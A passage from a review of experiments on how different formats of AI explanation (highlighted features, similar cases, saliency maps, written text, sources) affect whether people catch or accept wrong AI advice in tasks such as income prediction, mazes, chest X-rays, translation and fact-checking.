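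Before seeing any advice, participants were right on 31 of the 78 cases that later came with wrong advice and feature highlighting. Afterwards, they were right on about half as many. Some of that loss is probably due to the advice and not the highlighting. Chen and colleagues did not include a condition with advice and no explanation, so the comparison with unaided judgement cannot separate the two effects. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is less affected by this problem, because both came with the AI's advice. But the counts come from only 26 people, most of them with experience in machine learning, and Chen and colleagues call their numerical analysis exploratory.

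The complementary performance also depends on the extra errors. On ordinary data, the random forests were right 80.8% of the time for income and 75.4% for biographies. If people behaved as they did in the study, they would score about 80.7% and 75.8% when shown similar cases, about the same as if they accepted every answer. With feature highlighting, they would score only about 73% on both tasks.

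Chen and colleagues used the recordings to work out how people came to overrule the AI, and they describe three pathways:

- **Intuition about the outcome.** A participant who knew that truck drivers hauling private goods can earn good money ignored the AI's prediction for one of them.
- **Intuition about the features.** People look through the explanation for something that discredits the prediction, such as a heavy weight on a fact that they consider irrelevant.
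- **Intuition about the AI's limits.** People see a sign that the AI is unreliable on this kind of case, such as a wrong prediction for a very similar person.

Feature highlighting seemed to interfere with people's intuition about the outcome. Coloured words drew attention before people had read the biography, and one participant complained that the highlights made them "think less". In 18 cases, a participant who had been right alone accepted the AI's error after seeing highlighted features. In eight, the participant admitted having little idea of the answer and deferred to the AI, and in six the explanation seemed reasonable. In the other four, the participant disagreed with the explanation but accepted the answer anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that people will reject an answer when its explanation is bad.

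Highlighted features could also mislead people when the AI was right. In 6 of 95 instances, participants abandoned a correct answer that the AI agreed with, mostly because they objected to a detail such as the exact weight of a feature. This never happened when the explanation showed similar cases instead.

People shown similar cases were freer to read the case at hand first, and they sometimes learned something about it from the examples. One participant changed a guess from psychologist to teacher after recognising an organisation mentioned in both the biography and one of the examples. But the clearest benefit came from showing the AI's record on the similar cases. In 23 of the 78 cases with wrong advice, the AI had been wrong on both similar cases, and people gave the right answer in 20 of those 23. They gave the right answer in only 14 of the other 55, which is little better than with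 feature highlighting. When the AI's advice was right, it had never been wrong on both similar cases, so two errors were a reliable warning.

This suggests that the true answers mattered more than the similarity between cases. By contrast, the examples in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) had no labels. In that study, 274 people named the species of birds in photographs, with advice from an image classifier that was right on 7 of 12. The advice came alone, with a SHAP heat map, with two similar training photographs, or with both. None of the explanations significantly improved reliance compared with advice alone, and the similar photographs made people more likely to give up right answers. When people were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 88.8% of the time with no explanation, 79.3% with similar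 photographs, and 72.7% with both photographs and heat maps.

Casolin and colleagues left out the labels so that the examples would not contain more information than the heat maps. This makes the comparison of styles fair, but it removes the sign of unreliability that Chen and colleagues' participants found most useful. Without labels, two photographs that resemble the bird mostly look like support for the AI's answer. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the missing labels may not be the only reason for the different results.

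People in Chen and colleagues' study did not reliably recognise which explanation helped them. Eleven preferred feature highlighting and ten preferred similar cases, but seven of the eleven who preferred highlighting had done better with similar cases. The biography task is also now a poor test of AI help. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) reran it with multimodal language models in place of people, and the models were so accurate on their own that a classifier's advice could help them little.

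### When highlighting helped people reject errors

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021) got a more favourable result for highlighting in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*. They showed 200 online participants plot summaries of films that an AI had assigned to two or three genres, and asked whether all the genres were correct. The AI used a separate logistic regression classifier for each genre, which weighs the words in a text much as the SVM does. Exactly half of the films had at least one wrong genre.

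Every participant judged ten films with each of four interfaces. One showed only the predicted genres, one added the AI's confidence in each genre, one let people click on a genre to highlight the sentences that most influenced the prediction, and one had both additions. Accuracy was 57.7% with the genres alone, 57.7% with confidence, 60.4% with highlighted sentences and 62.2% with both. Highlighting alone made people agree with the AI significantly less often, but it raised accuracy significantly only when they also saw the confidence values.

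The published averages are enough to calculate error recovery. The table includes the two earlier studies that allow the same calculation, but only rows from the same study are comparable.

| Study | Shown with the AI's verdict | Right when the AI is right | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan | heat map | 79% | 26% |
| Chen and colleagues | highlighted features | 88% | 21% |
| Chen and colleagues | similar cases with true answers | 88% | 44% |
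| Qu and colleagues | nothing | 81% | 34% |
| Qu and colleagues | confidence | 82% | 33% |
| Qu and colleagues | highlighted sentences | 80% | 41% |
| Qu and colleagues | highlighted sentences and confidence | 83% | 41% |

Highlighted sentences raised error recovery by about seven percentage points and hardly changed how often people accepted correct advice. However, participants were still not sceptical enough, accepting about 59% of the films with a wrong genre even with both additions. Qu and colleagues put the remaining problem at about 40%, which seems to be the share of accepted films that had a wrong genre.

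One of the AI's mistakes shows how the highlighting could help. The AI labelled a film as Crime, and the sentence that most influenced it introduced the hero as an insurance agent with a problem. The AI had probably responded to the word "agent", but a person reading the sentence can see that it isn't evidence of a crime film.

Qu and colleagues' result differs from Chen and colleagues' partly because the two studies used different baselines. Qu and colleagues compared an AI verdict with highlighting to the same verdict without it, while Chen and colleagues compared highlighting to no AI at all. Highlighting could reduce overreliance in the first comparison and still seem to increase it in the second, because seeing the verdict makes people more likely to repeat its errors.

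The AI's highlights also differed. A whole sentence includes context that a single word lacks, so a reader can judge whether "agent" means a spy or an insurance salesman. Each highlighted sentence also belonged to one specific claim, such as that the film is a crime film, and one bad claim was enough to reject the whole answer. A reader can't check a bar showing that age counted towards a high income in the same way. These differences should matter if the verifiability account is right, but no experiment here varied them one at a time.

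Highlighted sentences helped most with a genre that people found confusing. For films labelled Period Piece, accuracy rose from 38.1% with the genres alone to 51.1% with highlighted sentences, perhaps because the sentences showed people what the label meant. However, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) interviewed participants in a later study, *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, and found that such features sometimes led them to make mistakes.

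### Rules, summaries and longer text

An explanation can also be a rule. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues tested rules called anchors. An anchor lists a few facts about a case that are enough to determine the model's prediction, whatever the other facts are. The 300 participants predicted either a person's income bracket or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A neural network that was about 82% accurate gave advice on income, and an SVM that was about 68% accurate gave advice on reoffending. Each participant judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

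On the income task, advice raised accuracy over no advice, but adding the rule made no significant further difference. On the reoffending task, neither the advice nor the rule had a significant effect. An anchor only marks the facts that settled the prediction, though it may read like a reason, so this was another test of feature highlighting.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, compared explanations of single predictions with summaries of how a model generally behaves. They reanalysed data from 242 people in two earlier experiments, one on loan applications with a random forest and one on job applicants with XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees in sequence. Participants saw each model's confidence. When the AI was right, people's odds of answering correctly were 1.46 times as high with an explanation of the single prediction as with a summary, and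 high model confidence nearly tripled those odds.

Neither figure shows better judgement, because on cases where the AI is right, greater accuracy just means that people accepted its answer more often. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of the single prediction reduced overreliance among people who enjoy effortful thinking less than most, and increased it among those who enjoy it more. If the pattern is real, it counts against the idea that thoughtful people will use a detailed explanation to catch errors, but it rests on only 133 decisions and is barely significant. The comparison between explanations and summaries is also imperfect, since the "summary" in the loan experiment was an anchor rule, which Alufaisan and colleagues used to explain individual predictions.

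Written explanations from a language model are closer than any of these to phenomenon-describing explanations. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and Chouhan (2026) had OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 label US news articles by political leaning and explain its labels briefly or in detail. Among 124 participants, the odds of changing a decision were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones. For example, if 10% of decisions changed after a brief explanation, about 25% would change after a detailed one.

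Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped people interpret the articles, but also found that they could increase confidence and agreement with GPT-4 when its label differed from the label for the publisher. People were not necessarily wrong to agree, because a conservative newspaper can print a liberal article. Political leaning is partly a matter of interpretation, so it is hard to score a change of mind as an improvement or a mistake. The experiment is good evidence that longer written explanations change people's judgments more, as the persuasion account predicts, but much weaker evidence about whether they make those judgments more accurate.

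### Pooled analyses

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) statistically combined the results of many experiments. It found that people did better with explained AI advice than alone, but that adding explanations to the advice made no detectable difference. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Including explanations made no significant difference to this result.

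These averages are consistent with most of the experiments above, but they are little help in comparing explanation formats. Chen and colleagues note that most studies of AI decision support up to 2023 used feature-based explanations, so averages over that literature mostly reflect highlighted words and weighted features. Average accuracy also combines the effects of explanations when the AI's advice is right with their effects when it is wrong. Comparing the two formats properly requires experiments that give people the same AI answer, with highlighting in one condition and a description of the case in another.

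## Experiments that show one AI answer in both formats: mazes and chest X-rays

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with mazes, and Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, ran one with chest X-rays. In both, people accepted more wrong answers when the explanation was in words than when it appeared on the image. The causes probably differed, because the words in the maze experiment were only directions, while those in the X-ray experiment described signs of disease.

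### Drawn and written paths through mazes

Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to say which one the path from the start led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and the researchers set its accuracy at exactly 80%, close to the 83.5% that people scored in pilot tests. The mazes were 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard).

Participants practised with feedback, then worked without it, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was. Those who got the easy and medium mazes did 30 with the AI, and the AI's suggestion was wrong for six of those mazes. Those who got the hard mazes did half as many because the mazes took so long. Someone guessing at random among the four exits would accept about 25% of the wrong suggestions.

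Some participants saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Others saw the same path written beside the maze, one word per step ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed either version closely would find the mistake.

The first study showed the drawn path to half of its 340 participants and gave the other half no explanation. Without an explanation, people overrelied on the AI much more for medium mazes than for easy ones. The drawn path made no detectable difference on easy mazes, which people could solve themselves. It made no clear difference on medium mazes either, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted one. On hard mazes, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy.

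The published estimate for hard mazes is 1.74, apparently on a log-odds scale. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong answer would be about 5.7 times as high without the drawn path as with it. For example, someone who accepted 60% of wrong suggestions without the path would accept about 21% with it.

For the second study, the researchers recruited 170 more people, showed them the written path, and compared them with the 170 who had already seen the drawn one. On both medium and hard mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about five times as high with the written path. The person in the example would accept 21% of wrong suggestions with the drawn path and about 57% with the written one, which is close to their starting rate. An additional analysis found no difference in overreliance between the written path and no explanation at any level of difficulty, so the written path seems to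 have neither helped nor harmed.

The two groups took part at different times, so participants were not randomly assigned to a format. This weakens the comparison, but both groups came from the same recruitment site under the same rules, and timing alone is unlikely to produce such a large difference.

The written path lists the same steps as the drawing and does not describe any pattern in the maze, so it is not a phenomenon-describing explanation. It takes more effort to use because a reader has to keep their place in a long list and in the maze at once. The study is therefore a good test of how effort affects accuracy, but it hardly tests the effect of content. No participant saw a sentence that described the maze, such as "exit C is right because the corridor along the left edge opens into it". A reader could check most of that sentence in one place, perhaps faster than by tracing a drawn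 line.

In the third study, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to make the AI's mistakes as obvious as possible on hard mazes. They showed 16 new participants a drawn path that stopped where it hit a wall, and 15 others a path that turned blue from the wall onwards. They compared both groups with the 255 people who had done hard mazes in the first two studies. The path that stopped at the wall led to less overreliance than the written path or no explanation, but not detectably less than the full drawing. Nobody who saw the path that turned blue accepted a wrong answer.

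Fifteen people are too few to show that overreliance can reach zero. Even if 18% of people would sometimes accept a wrong answer in this condition, a group of 15 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The blue line also depends on knowing where the AI went wrong. Unless a separate program did the checking, the AI would have to detect its own mistake, and it would then presumably choose another path. The result is still good evidence that people reject an answer once they can see the mistake, and against the idea that they defer to an AI whatever it shows them.

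In the fourth study, all 114 participants did hard mazes, earning 1 cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.5 times as high at the lower rate, so some of the overreliance at low pay came from people not trying hard enough. Half of the participants also had the drawn path, which reduced overreliance more than the higher pay did. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 12 times as high without the path.

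These results support the cost-benefit account of overreliance, as does a small fifth study that measured how much people valued the explanations. On medium mazes, people would give up about 19 more credits out of 100 (roughly two cents) for the drawn path than for the written one.

The maze results may not apply to ordinary highlighting, because the drawn path shows every step from the start to the exit, while a saliency map only shows which regions mattered. The researchers had also tried a similar experiment with questions about Wikipedia articles, where the explanation highlighted the answer in the text, but they stopped early because the effects did not look large. They suspect the task was too easy, since many participants reported skimming the articles for key words. Drawing beat writing in the mazes because it was much easier to check, but in another task a sentence could be easier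 to check.

### Saliency maps and sentences on chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues used a working medical AI and recruited people who could plausibly use one. The 85 participants, doctors and medical students mostly from the UK and Romania, had some training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images, and the top 20% earned double. For each image, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on 70% of them.

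Participants saw 20 images in each of four conditions: the suggestion alone, or the suggestion with a saliency map, a text, or both. The researchers told them that each condition used a different AI, but the suggestions all came from the same image classifier. Grad-CAM produced the maps, and a language model trained on explanations in real radiology reports wrote the texts. Those explanations link a finding to its evidence and often mention location, size, severity or certainty. Unlike the maze directions, the texts were phenomenon-describing explanations. The model wrote each text after it had settled on a finding, so the text supported the AI's suggestion whether or not the suggestion was right.

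Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI's advice was wrong, participants scored 6.2 percentage points lower with only the text than with the saliency map, and 7.3 points lower than with both. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with only the text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

The lack of an overall difference may mostly reflect how often the AI was right. Its advice was wrong in 30 of every 100 cases, so a drop of six or seven percentage points in accuracy on those cases means about two fewer right answers. A gain of about three points on the other 70 would offset that loss. If the AI were wrong more often, the same changes would lower overall accuracy.

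### When the explanation is right and the advice is wrong

An explanation can be right about the X-ray even when the diagnosis is wrong, or vice versa. To measure this, Kayser and colleagues had three experienced radiologists judge the AI's suggestions and rate how correct each explanation was from 1 to 7. The radiologists checked the explanations only against the X-ray, so the ratings did not measure faithfulness. When a suggestion was wrong, they rated how well the explanation picked out features that would be relevant to the suggested finding. A text explanation could score well for describing a real shadow on the lung even if the shadow had another cause.

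The researchers then divided explanations at the median rating, which gave four combinations. They illustrated each one with a case from the study.

| | Explanation rated less correct | Explanation rated more correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice wrong | *Revealing*: the AI wrongly suggests atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and the poor explanation helps people notice the error | *Misleading*: the AI wrongly suggests bleeding into the lung's air sacs, and the good explanation leads people to agree |
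| AI advice right | *Confusing*: the AI correctly identifies aspiration (inhaled food or liquid), but the poor explanation makes people doubt it | *Convincing*: the AI correctly identifies pneumonia, and the good explanation helps people accept it |

In the revealing and convincing cases, the quality of the explanation matches the quality of the advice. In these cases, people scored 6.3 points higher with both the map and the text than with no explanation, 7.1 points higher than with the text alone and 4.5 points higher than with the map alone. Another passage of the paper gives the first difference as 4.3 points, not 6.3. The benefit of the combination remained significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, though some of their other results did not.

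In the misleading and confusing cases, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with the map than with no explanation, and 3.9 points lower with the combination, although the second difference narrowly missed significance. People presumably used the explanation to judge whether the advice was right, which works only when bad explanations come with bad advice.

Participants who saw only the text explanation responded less to how correct it was. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, they scored 6.6 points higher than with the saliency map, because they agreed anyway. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was good, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than people with no explanation. When participants correctly rejected the AI's suggestion, they rated the saliency map as more helpful the less correct it was. A map centred on an irrelevant part of the chest is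 easy to recognise as a bad sign, but a badly mistaken sentence can still read like an ordinary radiology report.

A doctor cannot use the four categories during a diagnosis, because sorting a case into one requires knowing whether the AI is right. Developers could use them as a target by building systems whose explanations become visibly worse when the answer is likely to be wrong. Such a system would be a realistic version of Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary one, which highlights punctuation marks whenever it makes a mistake.

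The categories were also not randomly assigned. If a wrong suggestion has a well-rated explanation, the X-ray probably does look like the suggested disease and might have misled people without any explanation. Kayser and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each group with people who saw similar images and no explanation. But each type of explanation had its own ratings, so the sets of images were not exactly the same. The radiologists agreed only moderately about which findings were present, so some of the AI's "errors" were probably debatable.

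### Decision times and preferences

The table compares accuracy in the revealing and convincing cases with two results from the whole experiment. The accuracy figures come from the published score for text and the differences reported above. A preference rank of 1 is best.

| Shown with the AI's suggestion | Accuracy when explanation and advice matched | Average time per image | Average preference rank |
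|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.3% | 36.0 seconds | 2.98 |
| Saliency map | 79.1% | 39.6 seconds | 3.11 |
| Text | 76.5% | 42.8 seconds | 1.85 |
| Saliency map and text | 83.6% | 43.1 seconds | 2.05 |

Participants took about seven seconds longer with the text than with no explanation, so they were not accepting the AI's answers to save time. The timings don't show whether they spent those seconds reading the sentence or looking at the X-ray again. They took no longer over incorrect explanations than over correct ones, which suggests that mistakes rarely prompted a second look. Adding the map to the text did not significantly increase the time they took.

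Participants liked the text best on average, even though that format made them most likely to accept wrong advice. They ranked the saliency map slightly below no explanation. They also guessed that the AI with the saliency map was 17% less accurate than the AI with the text, although both gave equally accurate advice. Their preferences were partly justified, because the combination came a close second and 40% ranked it first.

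### Why text led to more overreliance

In the mazes, the written directions were probably too much work to use. People who got them accepted about as many wrong answers as people with no explanation, and "left, up, right" contains no argument that could persuade anyone. The drawn path did help, which is enough to explain the gap between the two formats.

Effort cannot fully explain the X-ray results. If people had ignored the text explanations, they should have agreed with the advice as often as they did without them. But the text made them more likely to agree, both when the advice was wrong and the text's content was good and when the advice was right and the content was poor. The persuasion account predicts this for readers who cannot easily test what they are told. The participants could read an X-ray, but many may not have been able to tell whether a faint shadow at the base of a lung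 suggested pneumonia.

The persuasion account does not easily explain the result for the combined format, though. People who saw both explanations read a text from the same model, yet when the AI was wrong they scored 7.3 points higher than people with the text alone. Perhaps the map helped by showing them where to look, so they could compare the sentence with that part of the X-ray. This would fit the cost-benefit account, because the map makes the text easier to check. It would also fit the prediction by Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues that a description tied to a location should do better than either a description or a highlight alone.

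Alternatively, the map may have made people trust the AI less. Participants thought poorly of the AI that showed only maps, and a strange-looking map might have made them doubt the sentence beside it. General distrust should also make people reject right advice, and there is some sign that it did. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, participants scored 5.7 points lower with the combination than with the text alone. But distrust would not explain why the combination did best overall when explanation and advice matched, since those cases include right advice with good explanations. Perhaps both effects occurred.

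An experimenter could separate these two possibilities by pairing the same text with either the real map or a map taken from another X-ray. If people use the map to check the text, only the real map should help them tell right advice from wrong. If any map makes people more sceptical, both should reduce agreement with the AI. In Lai and Tan's experiment, randomly placed highlights on hotel reviews instead made people follow the AI more, but those participants had almost no ability to judge the reviews on their own.

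Part of the text's effect may also have a simpler explanation. Participants believed that each condition had its own AI, and they thought the one that wrote sentences was more accurate than the one that drew maps. They may have accepted its suggestions because of this overall opinion, without finding any particular sentence persuasive. This part of the effect might be smaller in ordinary use, where people know they are dealing with a single system.

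### Other studies with clinicians

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) came closest to repeating the X-ray comparison. Its 33 participants, mostly physicians with a few medical students, saw chest X-rays with a heat map, a box around the affected area, a written report, a chatbot conversation or a combination of these. They rated the box with a report highest on every measure, including 4.18 out of 5 for how understandable it was. They rated the heat map less understandable than no explanation, much as Kayser and colleagues' participants ranked it last.

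These ratings do not show which format helped people catch errors. Participants trusted about half of the AI's false diagnoses. Even with the box and report, 32% of their own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. The heat map led to the most false diagnoses, which seems to contradict the finding that maps lead to less overreliance than text. But each participant saw only one right and one wrong diagnosis per format, so a single difficult X-ray could explain the heat map's poor result.

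Other studies compared the same kind of AI advice with and without explanations and found small gains at best. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction and to 88.5% with a saliency map added. When the explanation led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explained advice, on a measure that weights cases with and without the disease equally. The average improved significantly, but 20 dermatologists did worse with explanations and 22 did no better.

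Explanations may do little against an AI that makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure that found a biased AI lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even with explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that visual explanations do not remove the harm from biased advice. It also reports that explanations from language models have contained a fair number of errors and made physicians agree more with suggested diagnoses. Whether that greater agreement is overreliance depends on whether the diagnoses were right.

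Clinicians seem to prefer explanations in their own terms. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which 63 surgeons and physicians gave clinician-friendly explanations higher scores for trust, acceptance and usability than raw SHAP charts. A high trust score is weak evidence that an explanation improves diagnoses, given how much Kayser and colleagues' participants liked the text that misled them.

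The kind of text may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw a *differential diagnosis*, which here meant the five most likely conditions, each with a short justification. The third saw step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

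Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone, 7.2 points compared with the single diagnosis and 9.7 points compared with the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow GPT-4 and when to overrule it. The table shows how often radiologists accepted GPT-4's diagnosis, or the first one on the list. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

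| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The radiologists who saw the list accepted far more wrong diagnoses, perhaps because seeing five possibilities made it harder to think of a sixth. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with almost no explanation. The reasoning therefore seems to have avoided the list's problem without helping radiologists catch more errors than a plain answer did.

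GPT-4 was also more often right when it reasoned step by step, so that group received better advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. Spitzer and colleagues then looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, participants' accuracy was 89.6% with the single diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. The researchers point out that this analysis leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference. But it compares the formats more fairly, because differences in GPT-4's accuracy can't explain the result.

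## Experiments on translations and factual claims that people cannot easily check

The radiologists who worked with GPT-4 could look at the scan and form their own opinion. Someone who doesn't read Spanish can do very little to check a Spanish translation, and most people can only guess whether lungs or skin contain more water. On the verifiability account, an explanation helps such people only if it gives them something they can check. Researchers have tried giving people written explanations, as well as material such as source documents to compare with the AI's output.

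### Four aids for judging a translation

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish and asked them to imagine passing on official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each participant saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations and judged whether each translation was safe to share or needed review by a bilingual person first. They made each decision unaided, then again with one of four aids. The researchers excluded one person who failed the attention checks, which left 18 users for each aid.

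Five bilingual judges rated half of the translations safe. Some of the safe ones had trivial flaws, such as an unusual word order. Nearly all the unsafe ones contained a critical error that the dataset's makers had planted, usually a changed or missing fact.

The first aid was a feature-highlighting explanation. A quality-estimation model, which predicts where a translation contains errors, marked minor, major and critical errors in the Spanish text in different colours. If it found none, participants saw a message that the AI had not detected any errors.

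The second was a phenomenon-describing explanation. Llama 3 70B, an open language model from 2024, received both sentences and wrote a one- or two-sentence assessment of the translation. The prompt covered quality in general, not whether the translation was safe to share.

The third was a *backtranslation*. Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English, so that participants could compare two English sentences.

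The fourth was a question-answer table. Llama 3 wrote two or three questions about the original sentence and answered each one twice, once from the original and once from the backtranslation. The table showed the two answers side by side, in orange if they matched and in blue if they differed. For example, if the original said that some patients have very mild symptoms, one question might be "What kind of symptoms do some patients have?" The answers "very mild" and "severe" would appear in blue.

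| Aid | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with the aid | Overreliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Ki and colleagues define overreliance as changing a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the aid, and underreliance as keeping a wrong one. They calculate both rates as shares of all decisions, whether or not the aid was correct.

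Every aid except the highlights improved accuracy significantly. Final accuracy was significantly higher with the table than with the highlights or the written explanation, but not significantly higher than with the backtranslation. The people given the table were also the most accurate before they saw it. Accuracy rose slightly more with the backtranslation (11.3 percentage points) than with the table (10.6), so there is little sign that the table's questions added anything to the backtranslation they relied on.

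The written explanation did worse than the backtranslation and the table because its readers abandoned more right decisions, according to the published counts. They abandoned 48, compared with 26 for the backtranslation and 28 for the table. In 31 of those 48 cases, the participant had been willing to share a good translation but wanted someone to review it after reading the explanation. Participants corrected nearly the same number of wrong decisions with each format, 69 with the written explanation and 68 with each of the other two.

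These needless reviews may not matter much to someone who mainly wants to avoid spreading false medical advice. On unsafe translations, people with the written explanation were right 68.1% of the time, almost the same as with the table (68.7%) and better than with the backtranslation (62.2%). It is harder to say why the explanation made people more cautious. One participant liked how it pointed out phrasing that was too literal, which suggests that Llama 3 sometimes criticised style as well as meaning. Ki and colleagues don't report how often the explanations were correct, so participants may have believed false criticisms or overreacted to fair ones.

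The highlights were at a disadvantage because they marked Spanish words for people who could not read Spanish. One participant called them useless because they didn't show what the marked words meant, and another thought they could only help people who already knew the language. The other three aids were in English, so the gap between the highlights and the written explanation reflects a difference in language as well as the difference between marking and describing, and the study cannot separate the two.

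The question-answer table suggests that highlighting can work well when people understand what they are looking at. Its blue and orange text is a kind of highlighting, and one participant reported rechecking the phrase whenever an answer was blue. A fairer comparison would highlight, for one group, the words in the backtranslation that differ from the original, and describe the same differences in a sentence for another group.

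Participants rated the written explanation, the backtranslation and the table as equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5, and the highlights at 3.83. These ratings did not reflect the correct decisions participants lost when using the aids.

Backtranslation relies on a second translation, which could hide an error or add one. The experiment probably favored backtranslation, because the planted errors mostly changed facts, and such errors tend to show up in a backtranslation. Ki and colleagues cite an earlier study in which backtranslation made people more confident without making them more accurate. Even with the question-answer table, people approved about 31% of the unsafe translations.

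### Explanations and sources for factual answers

In experiments on factual claims, people usually have a source to compare the claim with. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test in which 80 crowd workers checked claims using either a language model's explanations or passages from a search system. The workers relied too heavily on explanations that were wrong. Models were much weaker then, so the study now matters mainly because later studies built on it.

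Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, varied explanations and sources separately. Each of their 308 participants answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. They had also used ChatGPT to prepare responses from an AI called Theta, which answered half of the questions correctly. Theta's answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of supporting facts, with three links to sources, or with both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

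| Shown with the AI's answer | Right when the AI is right | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The explanation made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, as the persuasion account predicts. Sources made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. Without an explanation or sources, people accepted 78% of Theta's wrong answers and 67% of its right ones, presumably because the wrong answers to these questions sounded more plausible. People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones only when sources were available.

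Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and had supplied links, people who opened at least one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who opened none. When Theta was wrong and had supplied no links, people answered correctly 19.5% of the time. It isn't clear why even unopened links went with a slight improvement. Several participants said that links made an answer more credible, which should have made the wrong answers more convincing.

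People chose whether to open a link, so those who did may already have been more careful or more suspicious. Nearly two-thirds of them still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

Kim and colleagues also looked at the three explanations for wrong answers, out of 12, that contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered "yes" and then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People gave the right answer 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent. This supports the verifiability account, since a reader can find the contradiction without knowing anything about Brazil. But about 70% of people still accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved, and the contradictions arose by chance in only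 three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons.

### Evidence beside the verdict

Following a link takes effort, and readers may then have to search the page for the relevant passage. *Show me the evidence* reduced that effort by putting two evidence documents beside the AI's verdict, where participants could open them with a click. The 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. A small open language model gave each claim a verdict and a certainty score, and half of the verdicts were wrong.

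One group also saw a *verdict explanation*, which described how parts of the evidence supported the verdict. For example, one claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged it false, and the explanation quoted evidence that a windmill on a good site could repay that energy within three years. A second group saw an *uncertainty explanation*, which listed the passages that made the AI more or less certain and described where they agreed with or contradicted the claim. A third group saw only the verdict and the score.

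| Group | Used the AI's verdict when it was right | Used it when it was wrong | Opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Verdict explanation | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Uncertainty explanation | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

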